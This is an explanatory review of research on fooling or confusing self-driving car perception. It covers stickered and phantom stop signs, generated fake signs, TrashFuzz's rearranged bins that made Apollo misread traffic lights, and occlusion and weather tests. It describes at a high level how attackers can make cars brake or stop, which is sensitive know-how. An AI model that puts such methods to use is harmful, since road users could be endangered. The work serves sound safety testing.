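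Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation. These systems tie a detected sign to a place and keep it until the car has passed, whereas an ordinary tracker typically keeps a lost object for three seconds at most. Because a single detection is enough to store a sign, an attacker has to hide a real sign during the whole approach but has to make a false one appear only once.

The team turned this into a revised success metric. They divide the approach into n measured segments, and f₁ to fₙ are the shares of frames in which the attack succeeds in each one. They also estimate m, the number of separate chances the car has to store the sign:

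m = d / (v × t)

where d is the distance from which the car can detect an ordinary sign, v is its speed and t is the time it needs to store a sign. The estimated success rates are then

hiding = f₁^(m/n) × f₂^(m/n) × … × fₙ^(m/n)

appearing = 1 − (1 − f₁)^(m/n) × (1 − f₂)^(m/n) × … × (1 − fₙ)^(m/n)

Suppose a car can detect a sign from 30 metres, travels at 15 metres a second and needs one second to store the sign. It has two chances to store it, so m is 2. With two measured segments, the exponent m/n is 1. If an attack succeeds in 90% of frames in the far segment and 50% in the near one, its average is 70%. At these rates, a hiding attack would succeed 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of the time, and an appearing attack 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 95% of the time. If the car can store a sign in half a second, it has four chances, so the hiding attack's success rate drops to about 20% and the appearing attack's rises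 to almost 100%.

When Wang and colleagues applied the metric to published hiding attacks, the scores fell sharply. The sticker method's score dropped from 56.8% to 6.6%, even with white-box access. For patterns tested on models other than the ones used to compute them, the average score fell from 39.1% to 12.6%, much closer to the result from the real cars.

The metric is still an approximation. It counts a segment in which the detector misses 90% of frames as having a 90% chance of keeping the sign hidden. But at 20 frames a second, the detector still finds the sign in two frames every second, which might be enough for the system to store it. Multiplying the segments' probabilities also assumes that success in one segment is independent of success in the next. If an attack that works in one segment usually works in the others too, the metric will underestimate its overall chance of success.

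By the same formula, the slow driving on the car park roof made hiding a sign unusually difficult. If a car can detect a sign from 40 metres away and needs one second to store it, it has about 18 chances to do so at 5 miles an hour but only 3 at 30. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time in each one-second segment would hide the sign for the whole approach 15% of the time at 5 miles an hour and 73% of the time at 30. Attacks that failed on the roof might therefore work better on a road.

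Memorisation also can't explain every failed attack. The car that doesn't memorise signs still resisted all six stop-sign attacks. The car that both attacks fooled does memorise them, so its detector must have missed the altered sign throughout the approach. A simpler explanation for many of the failures is that patterns computed on public detectors don't work on the different detectors in these cars. Wang and colleagues describe memorisation only as a possible major factor.

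### False objects that commercial systems accepted

If a false object has to succeed only once, it should be easier to fool commercial systems by adding objects than by hiding them, and the experiments so far support this. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues tested a Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630, a driver-assistance device, using ordinary pictures of people and signs that they hadn't optimised against any model. When they projected a pedestrian onto the road, the Tesla braked. When they inserted a stop sign into an advertisement on a digital screen for 125 milliseconds, the car stopped in the middle of the road. The Mobileye device issued false notifications about signs.

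In these tests, the errors changed how real cars drove. An attacker needs no knowledge of the software, and the equipment costs a few hundred dollars. The size of the effect varied. In the pedestrian test, on a closed road, the car slowed only from 18 to 14 miles an hour. The cars had hardware from 2020 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current models.

The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which could not have detected a solid object where there was only light. Nassi and colleagues suspect that the car follows a "better safe than sorry" policy, reacting to what the camera detects even if the other sensors do not confirm it. This is reasonable for a system that must not miss a pedestrian, but fusion rules designed to catch missed objects can also let false ones through. Tracking involves a similar trade-off. At 20 frames a second, a stop sign shown for 125 milliseconds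 appears in only two or three frames. A tracker that required four detections in a row would have ignored it, but would also take longer to react to a real sign.

In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that resemble logos or street art but that detectors read as traffic signs. They developed the pictures on public models and tested them on two commercial cars from leading brands, driving past ten times in each arrangement. In 97% of runs, the car's display showed a speed limit of 5 kilometres an hour or a children-crossing sign that wasn't there. The disguise was only moderately good, since 21% of the 121 people surveyed took the pictures for real signs and 41% thought they were likely to appear in daily life.

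Ma and colleagues watched only the display in the commercial cars, so they used a simulator to test whether a false stop sign would make a car stop. The simulated car stopped in all ten runs with their picture and in none with three earlier pictures. It detected the earlier pictures only from close up, too late for them to affect its driving. One of them came from an attack method that has an 87.6% success rate with white-box access under Wang and colleagues' revised metric. That rate and the simulator result come from different set-ups, but they suggest that a single detection can put a symbol on the dashboard without stopping the car.

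False detections don't always require an attacker. Nassi's team also found that a standard detector labels people photographed in advertisements as pedestrians, and vehicles often pass advertisements. Stickered stop signs are rare and mostly failed on commercial cars, but these ordinary pictures expose a related weakness without any computation. On this evidence, the complaint that tests are unrealistic applies more to patterns that hide signs than to false objects in general.

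### What a component score can predict

A frame score can help predict what a vehicle will do if the tester reports it by distance, compares it with the score for an ordinary object, and accounts for the car's speed, brakes and tracker. With the redesigned attack on YOLO v5, the detector missed the sign in nearly every frame between 20 and 35 metres. A car that needs 20 metres to stop was therefore likely to run the sign, and did so in all ten trials. But if a detector finds the sign in nearly every frame before the braking point, hiding it at other distances will have very little effect.

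An average over all distances supports neither prediction. It also leaves out how long the misses last, which may matter even more for ordinary objects than for stickers. A tracker can compensate for a few missed frames, but a branch hanging in front of a sign looks much the same from one frame to the next, so the detector may miss the sign in all of them. Two objects can therefore have the same miss rate even if one causes brief, scattered misses and the other causes the detector to miss the sign continuously until the car is too close to stop.

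## Trash bins, benches and trees in ordinary places

A trash bin at the kerb looks much the same from one frame to the next, so if a car's software mislabels it, the mistake can last for most of the approach. Sun, Poskitt and Sun (2024), in *Are Existing Road Design Guidelines Suitable for Autonomous Vehicles?*, looked for such mistakes with TrashFuzz, a program that rearranges ordinary objects beside a simulated road until the car breaks a traffic law. The name refers to fuzzing, which means testing software with large numbers of automatically varied inputs. Sun and colleagues presented the study at a software testing conference in South Korea in May 2026 under the title *Natural Adversaries*. Their complaint about unrealistic tests comes from the same work.

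TrashFuzz uses free three-dimensional models of bins, benches, trees, fire hydrants and rubbish bags. It can move, turn or swap these objects but can't reshape them or add patterns, and it treats the car's software as a black box. This answers three of the four complaints about the reshaped traffic cone, because the objects look normal, stand in permitted places and can be arranged without inside knowledge of the software. It is much harder to answer the fourth complaint, that vehicles would almost never meet such a scene.

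### Placement rules as formulas

To define "natural", the team wrote 12 rules about where objects may stand. Eight come from Singaporean agencies, three from the Land Transport Authority's *Code of Practice for Works on Public Streets* (2018) and five from the National Parks Board's *Guidelines on Greenery Provision and Tree Conservation for Developments* (2023). The other four cover trash bins and draw on instructions from three American waste companies.

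These documents state specific distances, so the team could translate most of them directly. For example, a fixed object beside a road with two or more lanes has to stand more than 0.6 metres from it:

number of lanes ≥ 2 → distance(fixed object, road) > 0.6

The arrow means that if the first part is true, the second must be too. A stricter rule for single-lane roads requires more than 10 metres.

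Another rule stops bins from blocking the road or the footpath:

distance(bin, road) > 0 and [distance(bin, footpath) > 0 or width(footpath) − width(bin) > 1.5]

A bin is never allowed on the road. It is allowed on a footpath only if more than 1.5 metres remain for people to pass, so a bin 60 centimetres wide can stand on a 2.2-metre footpath but not on a 2-metre one.

One of the translations hardly works. The rule is that nothing may stand between a bin and the road, and the formula is

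distance(object, road) + distance(bin, object) > distance(bin, road)

If the software measures from a single point on each object, the detour past an object is always longer than the direct line, unless that point lies exactly on the line. A bench whose centre is a few centimetres off the line would block the bin and still pass the check. None of the team's random scenes broke this rule, even with seven objects.

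### How the search works

TrashFuzz describes each object with four numbers. Two give its position relative to the car's starting point, one gives the angle at which it stands, and one gives its type, as a number in the catalogue of models. One of the team's example scenes contains five objects:

| Object | Metres forward | Metres to the right | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench | 25.04 | 2.63 | 25.78° |
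| Large trash bin | 49.45 | 6.23 | 9.21° |
| Yellow trash bin | 60.55 | 4.14 | 91.98° |
| Red trash bin | 57.85 | 7.98 | 49.89° |
| Green trash bin | 18.95 | −9.83 (to the left) | 290.48° |

Even with only ten permitted spots and ten possible objects for each, there are 10¹⁰, or ten billion, combinations. Each test takes a complete simulated drive, so the program has to be selective:

1. It generates a random scene and has the car drive through it.
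2. It changes one object at a time, within the placement rules, so a scene with five objects yields five new scenes.
3. The car drives through each new scene, and the program calculates how close it came to breaking each traffic law.
4. The program picks the change that had the largest effect for its size and builds the next scene from it.
5. When the car breaks a law in a particular way, the program saves the scene and crosses that violation off its list. It stops when the list is empty or it reaches a set number of drives, which was 620 in the main experiment.

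To compare changes of different sizes, the program calculates a gradient:

gradient = (safety margin before − safety margin after) / (scene before − scene after)

Suppose moving a bin 2 metres brings the car's top speed 4 kilometres an hour closer to the limit. The size of the gradient is then 2 per metre. The program ignores the gradient's sign when it picks a change, presumably because a move that made the car drive more safely also shows which positions matter.

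The calculation makes less sense for the type of object, because catalogue numbers are arbitrary. Swapping object 3 for object 9 isn't six times as large a change as swapping it for object 4.

### Traffic laws as numbers

TrashFuzz takes its traffic laws from an earlier tool. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022), in *LawBreaker*, translated Chinese traffic regulations into signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about how quantities change over time. It adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Their formula for a red light is roughly

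always: if the light is red, the stop line or junction is within 2 metres and the car isn't turning right, then within 3 time steps speed < 0.5

with the speed in kilometres an hour.

A true-or-false answer wouldn't help the search much, because nearly every early scene would simply come back as "law obeyed". The program therefore calculates a robustness value, which measures how far the car stayed from breaking the law. For a speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour, it is

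robustness value = smallest value of (100 − speed) during the drive

A top speed of 90 gives a robustness value of 100 − 90 = 10, and a top speed of 105 gives −5. The car has broken the law if the value is zero or less, so the search is designed to lower it. This use of "robustness" differs from the usual one in perception testing.

Longer formulas combine these values by fixed rules. "And" takes the smaller of two values and "or" the larger, while "not" reverses the sign. "Always" takes the lowest value over time and "eventually" takes the highest.

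Suppose a rule requires a speed above 10 and below 100, and the car's speed ranges from 12 to 90. The two margins are 2 and 10, and the rule's value is the smaller one, 2. A search that used only this number would concentrate on slowing the car down and might never try to make it speed. The program therefore splits each law into violation goals, one for each way of breaking it. At a yellow light, for instance, a car can rush through when it has room to stop, or hesitate when it has already reached the line. The traffic laws in the experiment split into 82 goals.

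Some of the formulas are stricter than the laws behind them. In the translation that Sun and colleagues used in 2022, Article 38 says that vehicles are "allowed to pass" on green. Their formula requires a car at the line to be moving within two time steps if nobody else has priority. They explain that traffic laws leave much to common sense, while a computer needs exact limits. But a car that waits too long at a green light then counts as breaking the law, just like one that drives through a red.

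### What the search found

Sun and colleagues tested a vehicle running version 7.0 of Baidu's Apollo in a simulator called LGSVL. They got it to break 15 of 24 traffic laws only by rearranging street objects, counting each clause of a regulation as a law. The 24 clauses come from 13 articles, and the 15 broken ones come from eight. In most of these scenes the car hesitated and failed to proceed, and in a few it drove more aggressively.

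The team also measured how many of the 82 violation goals each search reached. The original LawBreaker varied the behaviour of other vehicles and pedestrians, but for this comparison the team made LawBreaker's search algorithm move the same street objects under the same placement rules. The last two columns below therefore compare the two search algorithms on the same kind of test.

| Added objects | Random scenes that obey all placement rules | Average goals reached by LawBreaker's search | Average goals reached by TrashFuzz |
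|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.0% | 11.25 | 13.25 |
| 2 | 32.0% | 11.5 | 13 |
| 3 | 17.6% | 12 | 15.75 |
| 4 | 10.1% | 15 | 15.5 |
| 5 | 5.8% | 14 | 18 |
| 6 | 3.1% | 16.25 | 18.5 |
| 7 | 1.6% | 18.25 | 19.75 |

The fall from 56.0% to 1.6% is mostly multiplication. For this check, the team scattered objects at random over an area of 150 by 60 metres in front of the car, including the road. If each object has a 56% chance of landing somewhere permitted, the chance that all seven do is

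0.56⁷ ≈ 1.7%

The figures show that placing objects blindly is a poor way to produce natural scenes, but they don't describe real streets, where people don't place benches that way. TrashFuzz makes only permitted changes, so all of its scenes obey the rules.

TrashFuzz's advantage over LawBreaker's older search is small. Each average comes from only four runs, and with seven objects TrashFuzz reached 17 to 22 goals while the older search reached 15 to 23. The older search had the best single run, but TrashFuzz had the higher average in all seven settings. If the two were equally good, one or the other would lead in every setting only about once in 64 experiments, so TrashFuzz is probably somewhat better at finding violations.

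### Bins taken for pedestrians and lights stuck on green

Apollo sometimes labelled a trash bin as a pedestrian and waited for it to move. It merged pairs of bins into one object, such as a vehicle, although the placement rules require half a metre between them. It also merged a bin lying on its side with the bench next to it. These errors lasted much longer than a frame or two, so tracking couldn't smooth them out.

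The team also placed 15 kinds of object at random positions along the car's path, at various angles, and recorded whether and how Apollo classified them. Apollo never ignored a trash bin, but it labelled the grey one as a vehicle, a bicycle or a pedestrian in different positions. It sometimes ignored a hydrant, a bus stop pole, a rubbish bag and a shopping cart. Ignoring a hydrant on the pavement does no harm as long as the car stays on the road. Ignoring a shopping cart is more worrying because it can roll into the road.

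Autoware made similar errors when checked in a different simulator, labelling a mailbox and a pine tree as pedestrians, and a bench and a fence as vehicles. The team checked only the labels and didn't have Autoware drive, so nobody knows whether these errors would have made it hesitate or run a light.

The most dangerous error involved traffic lights. When a few objects were in particular places, Apollo's traffic light software reported the wrong colour, although the camera images looked normal. In some scenes it reported red or yellow, which could keep the car waiting indefinitely. In others it kept reporting green whatever the light showed, and the car drove through a red light.

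According to Sun and colleagues, objects such as a roadside bin can make the software report a red light as green by overloading the perception system, so that the part responsible for traffic lights stops working properly. The reported green didn't change when the real light did, which would fit a program that had stopped updating and left an old result in place. If so, the software never confused red with green, and a colour test with thousands of pictures of traffic lights would not have found the problem. A record of when the program produced each result would show whether this happened.

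### Violations without any bins

Apollo also broke traffic laws when the team added no objects. In four such runs, it reached between 5 and 9 of the 82 goals, with an average of 7. That leaves about 13 of the 19.75 goals attributable to the seven added objects.

The first object accounts for roughly half of the increase, and the other six for the rest. Even this comparison may overstate the objects' effect. The search has nothing to rearrange on an empty roadside, so Apollo may have had fewer chances to go wrong there than in the 620 drives with objects. Running the empty scene 620 times would show how many violations come from repetition alone.

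The results from 2022 raise a bigger doubt. Apollo's perception software was still under development then, so Sun and colleagues followed Baidu's advice and gave the car the simulator's true list of obstacles. Apollo 6.0 didn't have to detect anything on the road itself, but it still broke 14 of the 24 laws when other vehicles and pedestrians behaved awkwardly. TrashFuzz got Apollo 7.0 to break the same 14 and one more, a clause about giving way at junctions.

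Apollo's planning software can evidently break most of these laws even with perfect information about obstacles. Two of the broken clauses concern turn signals, and mislabelling a bin would not obviously stop a car from signalling. The figure of 15 laws is therefore weak evidence about perception on its own. Better evidence comes from the individual cases where the team examined Apollo's outputs and found a bin labelled as a pedestrian or a red light reported as green.

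A physical test described by UC Irvine (2022) is similarly ambiguous. The university's researchers set up a course on the UCLA campus and found that boxes, bicycles, trash cans and traffic cones beside the road could make a driverless car stop abruptly. The cars ran Apollo and Autoware, according to Urgent Communications' *Research claims driverless tech still too easy to trick*. This suggests that ordinary roadside objects can disturb these systems, but Sun and colleagues describe the underlying research as an attack on overly cautious planning software. With such software, a car can locate and label a cardboard box correctly and still fail to drive past it.

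Testers could separate perception errors from planning errors by running every failing scene twice, first with the car's own perception and then with the true list of objects and the true colour of the light. If the violation disappeared in the second run, a perception error probably caused it. If the car still failed to proceed, engineers would need to look at the planner.

### How far the simulation can be trusted

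Apollo 7.0 dates from 2021, and LG stopped developing its LGSVL simulator at the start of 2022. Sun and colleagues used the newest version of Apollo available when they ran the experiments, but their results don't necessarily apply to later versions or to driving systems that rely on one large trained model.

The sensor data were also synthetic. A free model of a trash bin may look convincing on a screen but return simulated laser pulses in a different pattern from real plastic. If Apollo learned to recognise objects from recordings of real streets, this difference could explain some of its errors. The team reports that the camera images and lidar points looked normal, but a person might not notice a difference in the points that affects a neural network. Putting real bins in front of a real lidar would be a fairly cheap way to check the labelling errors, and the car wouldn't have to drive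 itself.

The overload error also depends on the computers. The team ran Apollo and the simulator on separate desktop machines, each with an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, and closed all other programs. The average delay was less than 0.1 seconds for every part of Apollo. The team reproduced each kind of error at least three times.

These precautions help, but an average can hide occasional long delays. If 98 results take 0.05 seconds each and two take 2 seconds each, the average is only 0.089 seconds. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres in 2 seconds, more than enough to carry it past a stop line. Repeating a scene on the same machines can't show whether those machines are too slow for it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out an influence from the test environment.

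It is also strange that a few bins and benches should overload a system built for city traffic, where dozens of pedestrians and parked cars may be in view. Perhaps certain positions trigger a specific flaw in Apollo, or perhaps the desktop computers were already close to their limit. Running the same scenes on a faster machine would help to show which explanation is right. Either result would be useful, because a real car's computer can also run short of capacity, and a car that keeps acting on an old green light is dangerous whatever caused the delay. But if a faster machine solved the problem, the lesson for engineers would be about computing power and detecting stale results, not about where the bins were placed.

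### Permitted scenes and likely scenes

TrashFuzz's scenes follow the guidelines, but this doesn't make them common, because the guidelines have other purposes. According to the Land Transport Authority's *Requirements for Street Work Proposals*, the street code covers how to apply for a permit to work on a public street and the technical requirements for laying utilities. The greenery rules keep trees away from things like drains, sewers and fire engine access routes. They specify where a tree may stand, but don't record how common trees are there.

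The rules also exclude some very common scenes. On collection day, people push bins against each other and leave them across narrow footpaths, and wind tips bins into the road. A TrashFuzz scene may not contain touching bins or a bin in the road, although cars probably encounter both more often than many of the arrangements TrashFuzz produces. In the example scene, the four bins stand at very different angles, which would be odd for bins put out for the same truck.

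Another difficulty is that the search is designed to find failures. One failing scene after hundreds of drives proves that a failure is possible, but it doesn't show what share of permitted scenes would cause one. To estimate that share, the team would need to test randomly chosen permitted scenes and count the violations.

The 2022 experiments suggest that random scenes might do surprisingly well. On Apollo 6.0, random tests reached an average of 18.75 to 21.25 of the 82 goals, depending on road type, compared with 23.5 to 25 for LawBreaker's search. Those tests varied traffic rather than bins, and many of the goals they reached may be harmless. But if randomly placed bins came similarly close to TrashFuzz's results, the case for taking the failures seriously would be much stronger, because they would appear without a clever search.

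Another informative test would be to move each bin in a failing scene by 10 or 20 centimetres. If the light still turned green, real cars could run into the problem in many different streets. If the error vanished, it would depend on an exact arrangement that would rarely occur by chance. Repeating the unchanged scene three times, as the team did, shows only that the error is reproducible.

A rare arrangement can still matter to a large fleet. If it occurs at one junction in 100,000, a fleet that crosses a million junctions a day will meet it about ten times a day. The real rate is unknown, and the experiment wasn't designed to estimate it.

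Someone could also arrange the bins on purpose, without special equipment, and passers-by would be much less likely to notice this than a patterned sticker on a stop sign. Finding the right arrangement is harder. To do so, TrashFuzz ran hundreds of drives with the target software and read the perception system's outputs after each one. Anyone can do this with Apollo but, as with the reshaped cone, an arrangement found there might not work on a commercial robotaxi. The team didn't test whether it would.

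### Changing the street or the software

Sun and colleagues suggest that authorities may need to consider autonomous vehicles when they write guidelines for street objects. They argue that the existing guidelines were developed for human eyesight, which may not match what a perception system needs. Their claim about eyesight is doubtful for several of the rules they used. For example, the rule on the distance between a tree and a drain probably has more to do with the tree's roots.

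Authorities can revise such documents. The National Parks Board's *Guidelines on Greenery Provision and Tree Conservation for Developments* (2026) is newer than the edition used in the experiment, and it states that changes may take effect immediately. However, nobody could yet say what a new rule should require. TrashFuzz finds individual scenes in which the driving software fails, but it does not establish a safe distance for bins. Any such distance might also differ between Apollo and Autoware, and the next software update might change it long before a city could finish moving its street furniture.

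People will break the new rules about where to put bins too, and a car that is safe only when every household follows them isn't ready for the street. It would make more sense to correct the labelling and have the car treat a traffic light reading as unknown once it is too old. Changing the guidelines might be worth considering if many different driving systems failed on the same simple arrangement, such as two bins beside a stop line, but so far only one system has driving results.

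Nobody seems to have published a rerun of TrashFuzz's failing scenes on newer software or with real bins. Research on misread traffic lights has continued separately. In *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026) added automated commonsense reasoning to a car's perception model. They report that this corrected mistakes the model had made about traffic light colours and obstacles in abnormal road scenes. A system that reasons this way might infer, for example, that a light must be red because traffic is crossing in front of the car.

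They propose saving effort by using the reasoning only when the vision model is uncertain. This might not catch Apollo's stuck green light, because a program that keeps repeating an old result may show no uncertainty. If the cause is overload, the extra reasoning would also use computing power that is already scarce.

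## A stop sign behind a parked ambulance, in rain and fog

Ordinary objects can also cause misjudgements by obscuring something the car needs to detect. An ambulance parked near a junction may cover part of a stop sign, and rain, fog or darkness may make the rest harder to recognise. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at NIST, the US standards institute, measured how close a car would get to a stop sign before detection software recognised it, in about 2,000 combinations of such conditions (*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, 2026).

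### Five detectors and 972 combinations

The team used five general-purpose detectors: two recent versions of YOLO and three built on transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models. All five were trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects, including stop signs, and had no extra training on driving scenes. The team compares this training to the general knowledge people have before they go to driving school.

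In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, a car drove straight towards a stop sign at a constant 30 miles an hour while the detectors processed its camera images. The team varied cloud, rain, fog, sun direction and sun height, with three levels of each. They ran every combination with four views of the sign, for a total of 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios: a clear view, an ambulance covering a little of the sign, an ambulance covering more of it, and a fire engine behind it as camouflage. Another 1,056 scenarios used harsher weather and added trees, bushes, poles, a pedestrian, graffiti and adversarial patches.

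Testing every combination lets researchers separate the effect of fog from that of darkness, but it also produces weather that rarely occurs, such as heavy rain from a cloudless sky in one scenario. The number of tests also grows quickly. Eight levels for each of the five weather settings would give 8⁵ = 32,768 combinations from weather alone. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest random sampling or a targeted search instead. *WZPlanner* (2026), a study of driving through roadworks, avoids it by grouping conditions into three sets. It runs each of its 76 scenarios on a clear day, at a foggy dusk and on a stormy night, for a total of 228 drives per planner.

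### How far away the car has to recognise the sign

The team judged each scenario by the distance the car needs to stop. With speed in kilometres an hour and distances in metres, the formulas are

reaction distance = speed × reaction time / 3.6

braking distance = speed² / (250 × friction)

and the stopping distance is the sum of the two. Thirty miles an hour is 48.29 kilometres an hour. With a reaction time of one second and a friction coefficient of 0.75 for dry asphalt, the car needs

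13.4 + 12.4 = 25.8 metres

On wet asphalt with a coefficient of 0.25, it needs

13.4 + 37.3 = 50.7 metres

A friction coefficient of 0.25 means a very slippery road. The team gives a range of 0.1 to 0.6 for wet or icy asphalt, and at 0.5 the car would need about 32 metres to stop. The dry-road figure assumes hard braking at just over 7 metres per second squared, although the team describes it as a comfortable stop. At a gentler 3.4 metres per second squared, the car would need about 40 metres even on a dry road.

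In the simulations, the team used a stopping distance of 25.55 metres in both rain and dry weather. A car that reliably recognised the sign from 30 metres away in heavy rain would therefore pass the test, although by the team's own wet-road figure it would stop about 20 metres past the sign.

A pass requires the mean confidence of the five detectors to reach 0.75 before the car comes within the stopping distance, and to stay at 0.75 or above from then on. Individual scores below 0.20 count as zero. The requirement to stay at 0.75 or above is meant to catch cases in which a car might start braking and then release the brakes because it no longer detects the sign.

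This is a strict threshold. If four detectors recognise the sign with a confidence of 0.9 and the fifth misses it, the mean is 4 × 0.9 / 5 = 0.72 and the scenario fails. A real car is unlikely to average five public detectors, and its developers may set a lower threshold, as Apollo's did. With a lower threshold, a detector finds more signs but also reports more false ones, and the best compromise may depend on the weather. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines whether using a separate threshold for each weather condition can help detect objects that a fixed threshold misses.

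### Thirteen and a half metres from the sign

With a clear view in good weather, the mean confidence passed 0.75 well before the stopping distance and kept rising. In Experiment 117 the weather was also clear, but the ambulance covered part of the sign. At 25.55 metres the mean confidence was almost zero, and it passed 0.75 only at about 13.5 metres.

The car covers 13.4 metres during a one-second reaction time, so it would begin to brake just as it reached the sign and stop about 12 metres beyond it, possibly in the middle of the junction. At 30 miles an hour, it would have to react within about 0.08 seconds to stop in time. Slowing down would be easier, since by the same formula a car approaching the ambulance at 19 miles an hour could recognise the sign at 13.5 metres and still stop before it on a dry road.

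It isn't clear how much of this delay was a perception error, because the team didn't report how much of the sign was visible at each distance. If the ambulance covered nearly all of it until the last 14 metres, the detectors weren't at fault and the car was going too fast for the visibility. But results varied widely between detectors during the last 25 metres, so some probably detected the sign while others missed it. At least part of the delay therefore seems to come from the weaker detectors.

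### What the bad weather added

Vassilev and colleagues describe eight failures in detail. These seven allow the clearest comparison:

| Experiment | Conditions | Mean confidence at 25.55 m | Distance from which it stayed above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 | Clear day, ambulance | About 0 | 13.5 m |
| 330 | Rainy day, ambulance | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| 325 | Rainy night, ambulance | About 0 | 12.5 m |
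| 689 | Night with cloud, rain and fog, ambulance | About 0 | 11–12 m |
| 156 | Heavy rain and fog, low sun, tree | 0.70 | 8 m |
| 438 | Clear day, altered sign | 0.40 | 8 m |
| 842 | Dense fog, low sun, altered sign | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

The ambulance caused most of the delay in recognising the stop sign. Rain, fog and darkness added only another 1 to 2.5 metres, which the car covers in less than 0.2 seconds. Rain would affect braking far more than recognition, since the team's wet-road figure adds 25 metres to the stopping distance.

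Bad weather made the detectors less consistent. In Experiment 325, the mean confidence rose to 0.68 at 16.5 metres, fell to 0.55 at 13.5 metres and passed 0.75 a metre later. In Experiment 156, where a tree partly covered the sign in a storm, the mean confidence was only 0.05 below the threshold at the stopping distance. It had passed 0.75 at 19.5 metres, but then dropped and became stable only at about 8 metres.

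The team selected these cases as illustrations, so they can't show the weather's average effect. Across the 972 scenarios, YOLOv8's confidence fell as the fog thickened, whatever stood near the sign, and its results varied most in dense fog at night. Vassilev and colleagues write that "a significant portion" of all scenarios showed robust performance, but they give no pass rate. Even an exact rate would not describe performance on real roads, because the grid gives a rare storm the same weight as a clear afternoon.

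### An altered sign in clear weather

In Experiment 438, the team changed the stop sign's contrast, texture and colour but put nothing in front of it. Mean confidence was about 0.65 from 43 to 34 metres away, fell to 0.15 at 31 metres, rose to 0.70 at 22 metres and fell again to 0.42 at 16 metres. It became reliably high only at about 8 metres.

By that last distance, the altered sign was worse than the ambulance, but at least some detectors recognised the altered sign from more than 34 metres away. A car that stores detected signs, as three of the four commercial cars did, might therefore store it early and stop normally. Storage can't help with the ambulance, because the detectors didn't recognise the sign behind it early enough. The ordinary obstruction may therefore be the harder problem for a complete car, which fits the poor results of most attacks on commercial sign recognition.

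Fog could remove this advantage. In Experiment 842, an altered sign in dense fog scored about 0.02 from 43 metres down to the stopping distance, so a car had no early detections to store. The final recognition distance alone would not show this compound effect.

The evidence on glare, which has played a part in failures on public roads, is weaker. In another run with an altered sign, the team simulated what it describes as severe sun glare and got much the same results as on the clear day. But the settings put the sun ten degrees below the horizon, where a real sun couldn't shine into the camera.

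### Two drives with a real car

The team checked the simulations with two real drives in which a person partly blocked a stop sign. A human drove the car, and the detectors processed images from its camera.

On the drive at 25 miles an hour, the mean confidence stayed near zero until the car was within its stopping distance of about 20 metres, and passed 0.75 at about 13 metres. With a one-second reaction time, the car would have stopped almost 7 metres past the sign.

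The drive at 10 miles an hour went better. The detectors recognised the sign with high confidence at about 28 metres, lost it at around 10 metres and found it again at 7 metres, just before the stopping distance of 6 metres. Vassilev and colleagues count this as unsafe because the confidence did not stay high. The car covered the 3 metres without a detection in about 0.7 seconds. That could be long enough for a tracker with Apollo's settings to drop the sign, but a car that stores detected signs in memory would probably have kept it.

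These drives confirm that a real obstruction can delay or interrupt detection. One drive at each speed isn't enough to establish why the detectors recognised the sign from so much further away on the slower drive. Motion blur may have contributed, as may the exact position of the person or the camera. The drives didn't test rain or fog. CARLA simplifies weather and its images aren't photorealistic, so the detectors may have struggled in simulation partly because simulated streets look different from the photographs they were trained on.

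### When all five detectors are wrong

The team uses the spread of the five scores to estimate uncertainty. If four detectors give the sign 0.9 and one misses it, the standard deviation is 0.36, which clearly signals a problem. But if all five miss it, the standard deviation is zero, even though the result is much more dangerous. All five missed the sign on the real drive at 25 miles an hour.

Vassilev and colleagues recognise this and treat a low mean with a low spread as a sign of systemic failure. A tester can apply this rule because they know a stop sign is there. The car has no such information, and the five detectors would all return zero at a junction without a stop sign too. The detectors also learned from the same photographs, so they may share some blind spots.

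The study covers only one class of object and leaves out tracking, maps and other sensors. Leaving out the map is reasonable for the temporary stop signs the team has in mind, at roadworks and on school buses, but a stored map could warn a car about a permanent sign long before the ambulance came into view. The results are therefore best read as a test of camera detectors under difficult conditions, and they cannot show how often a complete autonomous car would run the sign.

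### Weather added to recorded drives

A more common approach is to add artificial weather or sensor faults to recordings of real drives and run the perception software on them again. The best-known collections of these altered recordings are KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, which draw on 27 types of disturbance at five levels of severity.

The newest detectors do well in simulated bad weather. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that combines camera and lidar data. It scored 70.5 out of 100 on the clean nuScenes recordings, and between 68 and 69 in artificial snow, rain, fog and strong sunlight. An older detector that used only cameras fell from 41.7 to 5.7 in the same snow. Sensor faults affected the new detector more than weather did. Its score dropped to 47.3 when the lidar lost part of its field of view.

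However, Song and colleagues had pretrained the image part of their model on the same types of disturbance they later used to test it. On KITTI-C, this pretraining, which also exposed the model to driving scenes, raised the score in rain from 56.8 to 86.8. The gain on nuScenes-C was much smaller, from 66.2 to 68.8. The high scores show that the model can handle these effects, but they are weaker evidence that it would work in weather it had not been trained on.

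A small loss in detection can also have a large effect on driving. *GraphWorld* (2026) tested a complete planner on nuScenes-C, and the planner's average collision rate roughly doubled, from 0.08 to about 0.17, in artificial snow, rain and fog.

Combined faults are especially revealing. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *MSC-Bench*, tested six detectors that fuse camera and lidar data, using 16 disturbances. They calculated what share of its clean score each detector kept:

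share kept = average score with disturbances / clean score

The detector with the best score on clean data, 74.0, kept 62.1% of it when the data got worse. Another started at 72.9 but kept 67.2%, so it scored higher on the degraded data. Losing either some camera images or many of the lidar echoes had little effect, but losing both did serious damage. The reshaped cone exposed the same weakness, but here ordinary sensor faults were enough to reveal it.

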